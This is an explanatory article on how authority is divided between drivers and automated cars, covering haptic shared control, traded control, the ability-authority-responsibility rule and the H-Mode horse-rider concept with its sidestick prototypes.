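# Sharing authority between driver and automation: H-Mode, Conduct-by-Wire and manoeuvre-level control of cars

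## What authority means when a driver and a car both drive

Most cars that can steer, brake and change lanes by themselves still need a person in the driving seat. Research on sharing authority between driver and automation covers which of them may steer, which may decide to overtake, which may take a task away from the other, and how the driver can tell what the car is doing. The field borrows heavily from aviation, where autopilots raised the same questions decades earlier. Its proposals range from motors that add force to the driver's on the steering wheel to cars that steer themselves after the driver orders a manoeuvre, a self-contained unit of driving such as "change to the left lane".

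### Three levels of driving

Driving consists of several simultaneous tasks, and a car can take on one of them while the driver keeps the rest. The German engineer Edmund Donges modelled steering as a two-level process in the 1970s, and in a 1982 article on road safety he divided driving into three levels: navigation, guidance and control. German authors usually call the lowest level stabilisation, and many English-language papers call the three levels strategic, tactical and operational.

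A drive from Cologne to Frankfurt involves all three levels. At the navigation level, the driver picks the A3 motorway and may later leave it to avoid a jam. Near Limburg, the driver comes up behind a lorry doing 80 km/h in the right-hand lane. Deciding whether to stay behind it or move out, and which gap to move into, belongs to the guidance level. At the control level, the driver makes small corrections with the wheel and pedals throughout the drive to keep the car between the lane markings and at a steady distance from the vehicle in front.

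The levels differ most clearly in their timescales. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, a paper from an international working group of researchers, carmakers and officials, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) allow minutes to hours for navigation, seconds to minutes for manoeuvres, and milliseconds to seconds for steering and speed. They draw the levels as nested loops because each affects the others. For example, overtaking the lorry makes little sense if the Frankfurt exit is one kilometre away, and a gap that looked comfortable may no longer be so if the car has drifted towards the left of its lane. The boundaries also shift with the traffic, since drivers react to other vehicles only occasionally on an empty road but almost continuously in a queue.

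Donges (2015), in *Driver Behavior Models*, considers assistance most promising where the physical demands of vehicle, road and traffic exceed the limits of human performance. A driver may react too slowly at the control level or misjudge a closing speed at the guidance level, and help with one need not affect the other. A driver can give up steering and still decide when to overtake, much as a passenger might ask a taxi driver to move to the left lane.

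### Shared, traded and cooperative control

*Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of two people carrying a table to illustrate the basic vocabulary. They move the table together, and each feels through it what the other is doing. This is shared control, in which two parties act on the same control task at the same time. Suppose a third person walks alongside and calls out when to turn and who should go through the door first. Engineers would not normally call this shared control, because the third person isn't holding the table. But all three are cooperating, and the third contributes at the guidance level.

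In traded control, the driver and the automation take turns being in charge. A driver who switches on automated steering, lets go of the wheel and takes it back before the exit has traded control twice. Flemisch and colleagues treat supervisory control, in which a person watches a machine work and steps in when necessary, as a special form of trading. They also describe a halfway case taken from earlier work on automation, called partitioning, in which the driver steers while the machine controls the speed. The two share the driving task as a whole but no single subtask.

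Cooperative guidance and control is a broader idea that covers human and machine working together on manoeuvres as well as on steering and speed, whether they share control, trade it or do some of both. Flemisch and colleagues describe it by a cluster of attributes rather than a precise definition. Each partner should be able to predict the other's abilities and intentions, and tasks should pass back and forth between them. The pair also needs arbitration, a structured way of reaching one decision when the driver wants to stay behind a lorry and the car's software has planned to pass it. On this view, shared control can exist without much cooperation, for example when a motor tugs at the steering wheel for reasons the driver cannot work out.

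A design can also divide authority differently at each level. The car might plan the whole route while the driver chooses the manoeuvres and the two share the steering. In *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles*, a 2014 article, Flemisch and four co-authors classified two research projects by these levels. In Conduct-by-Wire, where the driver orders manoeuvres and the car carries them out, the two cooperate mainly at the guidance level. In H-Mode, which is modelled on rider and horse, they cooperate at the guidance and control levels together.

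Messages about the cooperation itself, such as "You take over", fit none of the three levels, because they don't concern the route, the lorry or the position in the lane. The 2019 framework puts them in a fourth layer that runs across the other three. Many of the problems between drivers and automated cars arise in this layer.

### What the SAE levels leave open

Public discussion of automated cars mostly uses a different scheme, the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a technical standard published by the engineering association SAE International. The levels classify a feature by the role its design gives the person. Level 0 means no driving automation. At Level 1 the feature handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. A Level 3 system does all the real-time driving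 within set conditions, and the person may stop supervising but must respond when the system asks for help. From Level 4 upwards the system can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help, and at Level 5 it is not restricted to particular roads or weather.

These are expected roles, and actual behaviour does not change them. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car remains the "fallback-ready user", because the manufacturer's design intent fixes the level. SAE International treats the level numbers as unranked categories rather than shares of the work, and rules out fractions such as 2.5. It also strongly discourages loose talk of who "has control", because lawyers and engineers mean different things by "control".

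So a buyer can learn little about authority from a car's SAE level. Two cars could both offer Level 2 lane changes, yet in one the driver starts every change, while in the other the car starts it and the driver can only cancel it. The levels don't cover automatic emergency braking or lane-keeping assistance, because these intervene only for a moment, but a car that brakes while its driver is accelerating clearly raises the question of authority. In its explanatory notes, SAE International expects a Level 3 system to hand back driving when the person asks. A Level 4 system may delay, for instance until it has left a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver to manage safely.

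### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

The most useful account of how authority is divided is the one Flemisch and five colleagues developed in 2012. It is based on four concepts that people tend to conflate in everyday speech.

Ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose an adequate action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time, so a skilled driver with half a second to react may lack the ability to avoid a crash. Authority is what an actor is allowed to do. Control is influencing a situation so that it develops as the controlling party prefers. Responsibility is both a duty assigned beforehand and the blame or accountability that follows afterwards. Ability makes control possible and authority permits it, but someone still has to act, and a sense of responsibility may move a person to do so.

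*Control authority* is the right to perform a given share of the control, and *change authority* is the right to alter the shares. In an airline cockpit, the co-pilot has control authority while flying, but the captain can take over at any time and so has change authority. Likewise, a car may have full control authority over the steering on the A3 but be allowed only to propose, not decide, when its turn begins or ends.

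The four concepts obey a rule, which extends earlier work by safety researchers on the tie between authority and responsibility:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Each actor's responsibility for control should not exceed its authority, because it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they had no power to influence. Authority should in turn be limited by ability, since giving power to an actor that cannot use it properly is unwise. When a parent crosses a busy road with a small child, the parent makes the decision because the child has little ability, and the parent alone is responsible for the outcome. The worst violation Flemisch and his colleagues describe is an automated system that does all the controlling while the human keeps all the responsibility.

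A machine cannot bear blame, so its share of responsibility falls on the people and companies behind it. Commonly, the developers are responsible for the system behaving correctly within the state of the art, and the driver is responsible for using it as the manual prescribes. Designers settle most of this division long before the trip, and courts or accident investigators revisit it afterwards, so the decisive choices are arguably made outside the car.

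The rule is a norm for designers that no experiment established, and its authors knowingly broke it. In one of their examples, from the European research project HAVEit, an emergency leaves the driver too little time to react, so the automation receives the right to take over. The driver keeps the right to take control back, even though he or she temporarily lacks the ability to drive. The authors accepted this inconsistency because the law at the time required that drivers could always override the automation. The framework has still lasted. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) keeps the demand for consistency but replaces "ability" with "capability", and *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, adds autonomy and accountability to the set.

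### Drawing the division

The 2012 analysis also includes a diagram that designers can use to check a system against the rule. Its base is a horizontal scale that runs from full human control to full machine control. Each point in between represents a division of control, such as 60% human and 40% machine.

The first step is to mark ability along the scale. One bar shows the divisions of control that the human can handle, and another shows those that the machine can handle. In the opening example, the human's bar runs the full length because this person could cope with any amount of help or with none. The machine needs the human to supply at least 20% of the control, so its bar ends where its share reaches 80%. Fully automated driving is therefore not available, even if the driver wants it. In a companion example, the human cannot cope alone, perhaps because the driving environment is difficult,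 and the workable divisions shrink to a band in which the human contributes 20 to 40% and the machine 60 to 80%.

Designers build only a few of the possible divisions of control, called modes. The diagram shows authority by drawing each mode as a small box on the scale, with a solid border if the mode is active and a dashed one if it is only available. In the opening example, a box for fully automated driving would lie past the end of the machine's bar, because the machine would have authority without the ability to match. Arrows represent change authority. A solid arrow means an actor can shift the division in that direction, and a dashed arrow means it can only suggest the shift. Vertical lines show how much each actor is actually controlling. A marker "C" shows the intended division, which a dashboard display would also indicate, and a marker "R" shows how responsibility is divided.

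The percentages should be treated with some caution. A fifth of the control might mean a fifth of the steering force, a fifth of the time or one decision in five, and the authors give no method of measuring it. They also grant that responsibility can hardly ever be given a precise number in advance, even if courts later divide a penalty by percentage.

The bars also change length. Heavy rain on a camera shortens the machine's bar, and drowsiness shortens the driver's. A division that satisfied the rule may later break it, and the driver and machine then have to change to another division, which is called a transition. A transition is mandatory when the partner in charge can no longer cope, and discretionary when, for example, the driver prefers to steer.

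### When nobody steers, and when both do

Transitions are risky because the driver's model of who is doing what may not match the car's. The driver's model comes from the manual, the display and past experience, while the car's may be just a variable in a program.

Suppose a driver presses a button for automated steering and lets go of the wheel, believing the automation has taken over. But the system has not accepted the request, perhaps because the lane markings are too worn to detect, and its software still lists the driver as steering. Each side now contributes only the small share of control suited to a supporting role, and the shares add up to far less than 100%. Flemisch and his colleagues call this a control deficit. In the opposite case, a control surplus, the driver and the automation both act as if in charge, the shares add up to more than 100%, and the two may work against each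 other.

They consider the deficit more serious because a car without enough control may crash. A surplus in highly automated driving mainly annoys the driver, and the system can resolve it fairly easily by giving the driver a larger share of control. One might add that a driver feels a surplus at once, as resistance in the wheel, but doesn't notice a deficit on a straight road until the car begins to drift. This reasoning applies to typical cases, and a surplus could clearly be dangerous too if the driver and the automation turned the wheel in opposite directions during a swerve.

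Pilots guard against both errors with a fixed exchange in which one announces "I take control" and the other replies "You have it". This works because neither pilot gives up control without saying so. In the counterpart that HAVEit's engineers built for cars, the automation withdraws only once there are clear signs that the driver has taken over.

### The ironies of automation

Having a person watch while the machine drives tends to work poorly, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her paper is about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, but the argument applies well to cars. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Manual skill then fades from disuse, although the operator usually has to take over when something has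 gone wrong and more skill than average is needed. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. A driver may also have far less time to prepare than a plant operator, who might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. A Level 3 car, as SAE International defines it, keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks for help.

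Researchers describe a person in this position as out of the loop. Merat and colleagues trace the phrase to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control, and report that in later studies pilots who had left the manual control loop were slower to detect changes in how the aircraft responded and recovered less well. Their definition for cars depends on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and whether the driver monitors the situation. Someone who has let go of the wheel but still watches the road is "on the loop". They wrote in 2018 that the common claim that automation leaves drivers less able to intervene still lacked concrete evidence.

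A year later, Flemisch and colleagues were more confident. They cited extensive research showing that people supervise automation badly over long periods and need time to take back control. Drivers spend part of that time moving their hands and feet, but most of it working out what is happening on the road. If that is right, a driver who has felt the automation's steering through the wheel all along should need less time to catch up. This is their argument for sharing control haptically, through forces that both driver and automation can sense, instead of trading it. H-Mode applies that idea. Conduct-by-Wire instead tries to keep the driver involved by letting them choose the manoeuvres while the automation steers.

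## Haptic shared control: two sets of forces on one steering wheel

Lane-keeping assistance, already available in many cars on sale, is a simple form of haptic shared control. It applies a small torque, or turning force, towards the middle of the lane while the driver's hands stay on the wheel, and the driver can steer against it without switching it off. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, set out the principle that human and automation both apply forces to a control, and its position remains the direct input to the vehicle. The front wheels therefore follow the steering wheel's final angle, whoever pushed harder, and the driver can feel that angle.

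### From a planned path to a torque

The software uses sensor data to work out where the car is and which path it should follow. In a lane-keeping system at Delft University of Technology, Abbink and colleagues had the software look 0.7 seconds ahead, about 19 metres at 100 km/h, to predict how far off the path the car would be. The software converts such an error into a desired steering angle, and a motor pulls the steering wheel towards it. The driver feels the pull and may go along with it, resist it or leave their hands loose. The combined torque from driver and motor turns the wheel, the car changes course, and the software measures the error again.

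Any self-steering car has to compute a steering angle. In haptic shared control, that angle affects the road wheels only through a force that the driver can feel and oppose. Griffiths and Gillespie, two early researchers in the field, compared the motor in 2005 to a spring that ties the steering wheel to a moving "home" position. In its simplest form, the spring gives this equation:

T = T_driver + K × (θ_auto − θ)

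T is the combined torque from driver and motor, θ is the actual angle of the steering wheel, and θ_auto is the angle the software has computed. The motor adds nothing when the wheel is at the computed angle, and it pulls back harder the further the driver turns away from that angle. K, the gain, is the stiffness of the spring and determines how much the pull increases with the difference between the two angles.

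Suppose a driver on a motorway wants to overtake and needs to hold the wheel 5 degrees to the left, while the automation plans to stay in lane and computes an angle of zero. The tyres also pull the wheel back towards straight ahead with 0.2 newton-metres (Nm) for each degree. The table compares a low gain of 0.1 Nm per degree with a high gain of 1 Nm per degree, both in this case and in the opposite one, where the automation starts a lane change that the driver doesn't want. The figures are invented for illustration.

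| Situation | No guidance | Low gain | High gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver steers 5° left, automation computes 0° | 1.0 Nm from the driver | 1.5 Nm | 6.0 Nm |
| Driver holds the wheel straight, automation computes 5° left | 0 Nm | 0.5 Nm | 5.0 Nm |
| Driver lets go, automation computes 5° left | Wheel stays at 0° | Wheel turns 1.7° | Wheel turns 4.2° |

At the low gain, the driver changes lane with slightly more effort than usual. At the high gain, the same manoeuvre takes about as much force at the rim of the wheel as holding up a three-kilogram bag, and a driver who applies only 1.5 Nm turns the wheel by little more than a degree. But if the driver lets go at the low gain, the spring is too weak to overcome the tyres, and the car turns much less than the software intended. Griffiths and Gillespie recognised that a weaker spring is easier to overpower but lets errors grow.

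### Gain as authority

Abbink and colleagues call the stiffness around the computed angle the *level of haptic authority*. The driver steers alone when the stiffness is zero, the car in effect steers itself when the stiffness is too high for any driver to overcome, and the stiffness can be set anywhere in between. For steering, at least, engineers can therefore measure and adjust how control authority is divided.

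The driver's arms have stiffness too. People can tense opposing arm muscles to hold the wheel against a disturbance, or relax them and let it move, partly by reflex. Authority can therefore shift in either direction without anyone pressing a button. H-Mode builds on this with an active sidestick and sensors for the driver's grip.

A designer can also vary the gain while the car is moving. Early versions of the Delft system stiffened the wheel as the car neared the edge of its lane. This works when there is only one sensible path, but a driver changing lanes needs a second. Griffiths and Gillespie kept their gain low so that drivers could override the guidance. Even so, when drivers had to leave the guided path, they worked harder and hit more obstacles than they did without guidance. Linking the system to the indicator would avoid this conflict, but drivers sometimes forget to indicate. The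 Delft software instead switched its target to the other lane when traffic allowed and the driver pushed the wheel firmly enough. Drivers felt the wheel's resistance rise slightly and then fall, and the rise was less steep if they indicated.

For obstacles that appear suddenly, the group had the motor reduce the wheel's stiffness around the angle that led into the obstacle. In urgent cases the stiffness fell below zero, so the wheel tended to move away from that angle. The driver still chose whether to go left or right, and the guidance then helped complete the swerve. In a 2010 simulator experiment, drivers with this system crashed less often than unaided drivers and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner. A car can also use high stiffness to block a lane change, which raises the separate question of when it may overrule its driver.

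The gain works differently on an accelerator pedal. A stiffer pedal pushes the foot back as the car closes on the vehicle ahead, but it cannot press itself down, so it cannot control speed automatically however stiff it is.

### Blending without a felt conflict

Everything so far assumes a fixed link between the steering wheel and the front wheels. Steer-by-wire replaces that link with electronics, and a computer can then mix the two steering angles instead of the two torques:

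θ_road = (1 − a) × θ_driver + a × θ_auto

Here θ_road is the steering command sent to the front wheels, and a is the automation's share. If the driver turns 5 degrees left, the automation computes an angle of zero and a is 0.5, the car steers as though the driver had turned 2.5 degrees. The steering wheel can still feel normal. In an emergency, the computer could set a to 1 and swerve without wrenching the driver's arms.

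The drawback is that the driver no longer feels the disagreement and notices it only when the car turns less than expected. Abbink and colleagues warned that drivers would struggle to know when and how to disagree with such a system. The same wheel movement would also produce different responses at different times, which could erode the driver's sense of how the car handles, and the driver would need that sense if the automation failed. This was a prediction, because nobody had yet studied the long-term effects.

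### What guidance did in curves

In 2012 Mulder, Abbink and Boer published a simulator experiment on driving through curves. The 42 participants varied in age and driving experience. The researchers compared manual steering with haptic shared control, and also let the automatic controller drive by itself at three strengths.

With guidance, drivers steered a little better and with less effort than they did by hand. They reversed the direction of the steering wheel 16% less often, the standard deviation of the wheel angle fell by 15%, and their largest deviation from the intended path shrank by 11%. Full automation reduced the largest deviation by 35% and needed no steering from the driver, but it left the driver as a supervisor.

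Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. In de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, Abbink points out that the gentle guidance kept its lane rather poorly when drivers took their hands off the wheel, so driver and automation together did better than either alone. De Winter answers that the strong controller did better than the human. Both are correct, because the comparison depends on the controller's gain. The experiment also had no traded-control condition, so it could not show whether shared control helps a driver catch a failure, which is its supporters' main argument for it.

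### The case for sharing and the case for trading

The 2022 paper grew out of classroom debates that its three authors had held over ten years. De Winter begins by listing six pitfalls of automation. Two are the fading skills and failing attention that Bainbridge described, and a third is workload that swings between boredom and overload. People may also rely on the automation too much, refuse to use it, or take more risks because they feel protected.

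Abbink attributes these problems to traded control rather than to automation itself. Like Flemisch and colleagues, Abbink expects drivers who feel the automation's steering to step in sooner, and also expects them to stay in practice and develop realistic trust in the automation. Abbink's evidence includes a 2008 simulator study in which the sensors failed silently just before a curve. The drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while those who had let the automation steer all left the road. However, Abbink wants shared control only while the driver is responsible for failures. Once a manufacturer accepts responsibility for the automated driving, Abbink too considers traded control the best solution.

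De Winter first objects that the benefits are small. On a narrow simulated road, drivers averaged 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre without guidance and 7.4 with it, in a task that machines do better than people anyway. De Winter also considers the 2008 scenario contrived, because the sensors failed completely at the worst possible moment.

The strongest evidence against sharing comes from emergencies. De Winter uses a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which the automation steered around a pedestrian. With shared control, some drivers still hit the pedestrian because their own steering was late or wrong. De Winter calculates that 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions under full automation, 55 under strong haptic guidance and 228 under weak guidance if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. The 99% is an assumption,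 and the calculation leaves out everything that happens between emergencies, including the hours in which a supervising driver stops paying attention. But it shows that letting drivers override the automation can lead to collisions when the driver is the one making the mistake.

Abbink would exclude emergency braking and emergency steering from the comparison, because they act only in moments beyond human ability and nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter thinks this protects the theory by ruling out its counterexamples.

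A car could use haptic guidance for ordinary driving and automatic steering for the last second before a crash. Engineers would still have to decide how the two interact when the driver is gripping the wheel.

Conflicting torques are also a problem in ordinary driving. If the driver wants to change lane and the software has not planned a lane change, the wheel pushes back, and no software will predict drivers' intentions perfectly. De Winter cites a 2017 survey of drivers' trust in which lane-keeping assistance scored relatively low, partly because of discomfort. Better tuning removes some of the conflict. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* reports a simulator experiment in which the automation steered for the coming curve in advance instead of waiting for an error to build up. Torque conflict fell by 70% and drivers' steering effort by 81%. This helps when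 driver and automation are both following the road, but they could still conflict over whether to overtake.

Guidance can also encourage speeding. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) found that drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with guidance and 105.7 km/h without it. The effect disappeared when the guidance faded out above a set speed.

The objections about after-effects and reliance rest on less direct evidence. Research on motor learning suggests that physically guiding a movement does little to teach it and may hinder learning. De Winter adds that drivers would have to keep adjusting between an ordinary wheel and one whose feel varies, and that nobody knows whether their skills would fade faster or more slowly than under traded control. Fatigue is a related worry, but the debate offers evidence only on workload. A 2018 study found that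 Volvo's Pilot Assist, which needs warnings to keep drivers' hands on the wheel, increased workload compared with manual driving. Petermeijer, the third author, suspects that long use could make drivers inattentive even while their hands are on the wheel.

Petermeijer's own test-track experiment gives shared control some support, because drivers preferred it to traded control. The car followed a path that passed uncomfortably close to a parked car. Under traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over. Under shared control, they could correct the path and keep the assistance, but had to push against it.

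Petermeijer chooses between traded and shared control according to how much warning the driver will get. Traded control works well on a structured road, where the car can request a takeover well in advance or bring itself to safety. In city traffic the available time is unpredictable, so the driver should already be steering under shared control. In the most complex streets, even shared control may have to give way to manual driving. This division is plausible, but the curves used to illustrate it are hypothetical, and Petermeijer notes that few experiments have compared traded and shared control directly.

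### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcyclist

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared how the two forms feel to drivers as well as how drivers perform. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* starts from meaningful human control, a philosophical standard for automated systems. This standard requires that a system respond to the reasons of the relevant people, and that at least one person can be held responsible for what the system does.

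The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, they drove along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling only the steering, and repeatedly pulled out to overtake slower traffic. Each drove once by hand, four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control. In the traded version, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 Nm of torque, and gradually resumed once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second.

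At some point in every automated run, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent the collision. Under shared control, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner, kept a longer time margin to the motorcyclist, applied less peak force and intervened more often. The researchers found no difference in the smoothness of the drive or in the average conflict between the two torques.

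Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how it was measured. Under shared control, reaction time ended when driver and automation began to pull against each other, whereas under traded control it ended when the driver's torque switched the automation off. The longer time margin does not depend on this definition and supports the same conclusion, though the effect was much smaller.

After each run, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. Shared control scored higher than traded control on control, understanding the car, working together, and safety and trust. George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. Ratings of responsibility were high in both conditions and did not differ clearly, perhaps because the experimenters had told everyone to intervene when the car behaved unsafely. Some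 participants still said they felt less responsible when the shared wheel forced them into a movement, and others said they felt less responsible when traded control left them with nothing to do.

The team had predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, and the data confirmed one: the more the two torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. The car was following a recorded path that never adapted to the driver, so a well-tuned wheel can apparently give an impression of cooperation when there is none.

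Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later reported *more* control, possibly because a late reaction calls for a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge. A driver's sense of control is a poor measure of how safely the driver can intervene. The study was small, its participants were young, and its traded control lacked the takeover warnings that a real car might give. It supports Abbink's claim about silent failures, but it cannot show how drivers would behave after months of use.

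### Letting software set the gain

If the right gain depends on the driver and the traffic, any fixed value will sometimes be wrong, so researchers have looked for signals a computer can use to set it. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, used the activity of the driver's forearm muscles. The system in *Personalized Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Considering Driving Capability and Styles* gives drivers less authority when it rates their current driving capability as weak, which resembles the rule that authority should not exceed ability.

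*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) describes a controller that adapts to how hard the driver is finding the task. It handles the speed and gap that a lane change requires, not the steering. The car's acceleration is the sum of the driver's input and the automation's. The software cannot directly observe whether the driver is in a low-difficulty or high-difficulty state, so it relies on an imperfect estimate and uses a different set of gains for each state. A second version adds a penalty for the automation's effort, so that it helps only as much as it needs to. In simulations based on recorded traffic, the first version smoothed out speed disturbances and shortened lane changes. The second intervened less but lost some of that benefit. The simulated drivers were mathematical models, so the results are little evidence of whether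 people would accept the help.

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Racing Coach*, tested an adaptive steering gain on people, whom they were teaching to drive a simulated racing circuit. Their motor torque has three parts:

T_motor = α × T_auto + β × T_road + γ × T_counter

T_auto pulls the wheel towards the computed angle, T_road imitates the natural pull of the tyres, and T_counter cancels the driver's torque. A single assistance level from 0 to 100 sets all three gains. At 100 the driver has no influence on the wheel. T_counter falls to zero by 60, and below that T_auto weakens until only T_road remains at 0.

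After each lap, the software compares the driver's score with a pass mark of 90. If the score is 70, the software multiplies the 20-point shortfall by 0.8 to calculate a provisional increase in assistance of 16 points. If the score is 96, it multiplies the 6-point excess by 1.5 to calculate a provisional decrease of 9 points. It then adjusts the result towards a planned curve, so that assistance fades gradually, and removes all assistance for the last laps.

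The 48 participants trained in three groups: without assistance, with constant full assistance, or with assistance that faded. After a ten-minute break, all of them drove unaided. The fading group averaged 86.8 points out of 100 and completed every lap. The unassisted group averaged 68.0 and the fully assisted group 63.4, which was not a statistically significant difference. Constant assistance thus taught people no more than practising alone. Drivers who suddenly lost the guidance also hesitated and turned late, which Shen and colleagues saw as signs of an after-effect.

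This supports part of de Winter's worry about reliance, although full assistance here cancelled the driver's steering altogether and so hardly counts as sharing. It also suggests that how guidance is withdrawn matters as much as how strong it is. In all of these adaptive designs the software changes the gain, so it holds much of the change authority. Between laps, Shen and colleagues showed the fading group the next phase of assistance. A driver in traffic gets no such pause and might learn of a change only from the feel of the wheel.

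## H-Mode: driving a car as one rides a horse

In H-Mode, the driver holds a control that pushes back. The driver can direct the car closely or leave most of the driving to it, much as a rider shortens or lengthens the reins. The idea began at NASA's Langley Research Center as a guideline for automated vehicles in general. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the Technical University of Munich then developed it for cars.

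### What the engineers took from the horse

*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) begins with a problem in airliners. Manufacturers had added automatic functions one at a time, often without an overall concept for the cockpit, and pilots sometimes could not tell what the system was doing. The group wanted one familiar image that designers could build from and users could understand, like the "desktop" for computers.

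They illustrate this with a cyclist who is late for an appointment and has to cross a crowded, unfamiliar park. Steering round people and trees while reading a map is too difficult, so the cyclist keeps stopping. A policeman on horseback crosses the same park easily while looking at other things. The horse avoids obstacles by itself, and the policeman feels through the saddle and reins where it is going. If the horse is unsure of the way, it may slow down, which draws the policeman's attention back to the path.

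Riders also vary how much they leave to the horse. On a tight rein, as in dressage, the rider controls the horse's movements directly. On a loose rein, as when the rider is roping cattle, the horse has more freedom, but the two stay in physical contact and the rider can shorten the reins at any moment. Flemisch and colleagues thought these might be the two ends of a continuum. For a first vehicle they suggested a motorised stick, which is closer to driving a horse and cart than to riding. They proposed that the operator could take the lead by gripping the stick firmly. They left open whether human and machine should ever contribute equally, or whether the lead should always tip to one side or the other, as on a seesaw.

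They also stated the limits of the comparison. Riding takes substantial training, and horses need vigilance even when the ride seems routine. They expected automated vehicles to require some of both, because the technology would never be perfect. The need for vigilance is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's point that people cannot watch a system for long when little happens. H-Mode relies on the driver to feel by hand some of what the eyes miss.

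The group ruled out a replica of a horse, a temperamental vehicle, and a vehicle that routinely drives without a human operator. Temperament matters because it affects authority. Horses live in a hierarchy and place their riders in it, so a horse may not follow a rider who seems unsure, especially in a risky situation. A car that treated nervous drivers this way would take authority from them just when they most needed to know who was in charge. The group asked for a vehicle that supports the user's wishes unless there is good cause to deviate, and that lets the user feel both how serious the situation is and what the vehicle is about to do. They did not define good cause, so the builders of the later prototypes had to define it themselves.

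### A stick in place of wheel and pedals

Several H-Mode prototypes used an active sidestick, a small motorised control stick beside the driver. Moving it sideways steers the car, and moving it forwards or backwards changes the speed. The stick can resist when the driver accelerates too hard, prompt the driver to brake, and push sideways. An accelerator pedal can also resist being pressed too hard, but it cannot prompt the driver to brake.

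*Haptisches Feedback im Spektrum von Fahrerassistenz und Automation* (Schieben, Damböck and colleagues, 2008) describes two ways to build the stick. With force feedback, the position of the stick is the command, and the motors return a force that reflects the state of the car. With position feedback, the driver's force is the command, and the stick moves to show how the car has responded. The second resembles ordinary handling of objects, which move when people push them. Both depend on steer-by-wire, which removes some useful information. For example, an experienced driver can feel a slippery road through an ordinary steering wheel, but the motors of a stick have to recreate that feeling.

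Older German dissertations supported the idea. Schieben and colleagues report that Bolte found in 1991 that drivers could follow a lane more stably with a position-feedback control than with a conventional steering wheel, mainly because people react faster to touch than to sight, which halved the delay in the control loop. In 2001 Eckstein and Penka each tried active controls in vehicles and found that the feedback lowered drivers' workload and often improved their driving. *Towards an H-Mode for highly automated vehicles* (Kienle, Damböck and colleagues, 2009) compared a steering wheel and pedals with several sidestick configurations and concluded that sticks could combine communication with "acceptable drivability". This is a modest claim, given that every driver would have to learn the new control. In DLR's own study, participants spent most of the first of two days practising with the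 stick.

The Munich engineers also worked out how the driver and the car could share control of speed through the stick. When the driver does most of the driving, the stick feels normal up to a speed that the software calculates from the legal limit, visibility and road conditions. At that speed the driver feels a step in the force. Going faster takes more and more effort, and the stick vibrates once the software rates the speed as dangerous, but the driver can still accelerate.

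When the automation does most of the driving, it keeps the speed within a range it sets. The engineers had two ideas for letting the driver choose a speed. In one, the driver brings the car to the desired speed and the stick's neutral point shifts to match. In the other, driver and automation exchange short pulses, or "ticks", meaning faster or slower, and the automation then drives at the agreed speed. The first design keeps the feel of the stick similar whether the driver or the automation does most of the driving, while the second resembles the stepwise settings of cruise control. In 2008 the group was still building both for user tests.

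### Three reins and how to change between them

*Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, presented by Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues in 2014, gives the most complete account of a working system. Their prototype has three modes. Tight Rein and Loose Rein come from the NASA report. In the third, Secured Rein, the driver in effect lets the car drive itself for a while, like a rider who has laid down the reins.

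| | Tight Rein | Loose Rein | Secured Rein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Driver, with light help from the automation | Automation, with adjustments by the driver | Automation |
| Choice of manoeuvre | Driver | Driver | Automation |
| Driver's hand | Firm grip | Light grip | Off the stick |
| Driver's attention | On driving | On the road and the next manoeuvre | Free for other things for a time |

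Tight Rein is haptic shared control, much like guidance through a steering wheel. In Loose Rein, the automation handles most of the control level while the driver keeps the guidance level. In Secured Rein, the automation handles both levels, but only on a specially certified road, for instance one with no unexpected roadworks.

The driver can change mode by pressing a button on a touchscreen or by changing grip. Pressure sensors in the stick measure how firmly the driver holds it, and capacitive sensors detect whether a hand is there. Once the driver has switched on grip-based changes, a tight grip leads to Tight Rein and a loose one to Loose Rein. Letting go leads to Secured Rein if the road allows it. The grip thresholds use hysteresis, so the pressure needed to enter a mode differs from the pressure at which the car leaves it. A driver in Tight Rein can therefore relax their grip a little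 without switching to Loose Rein.

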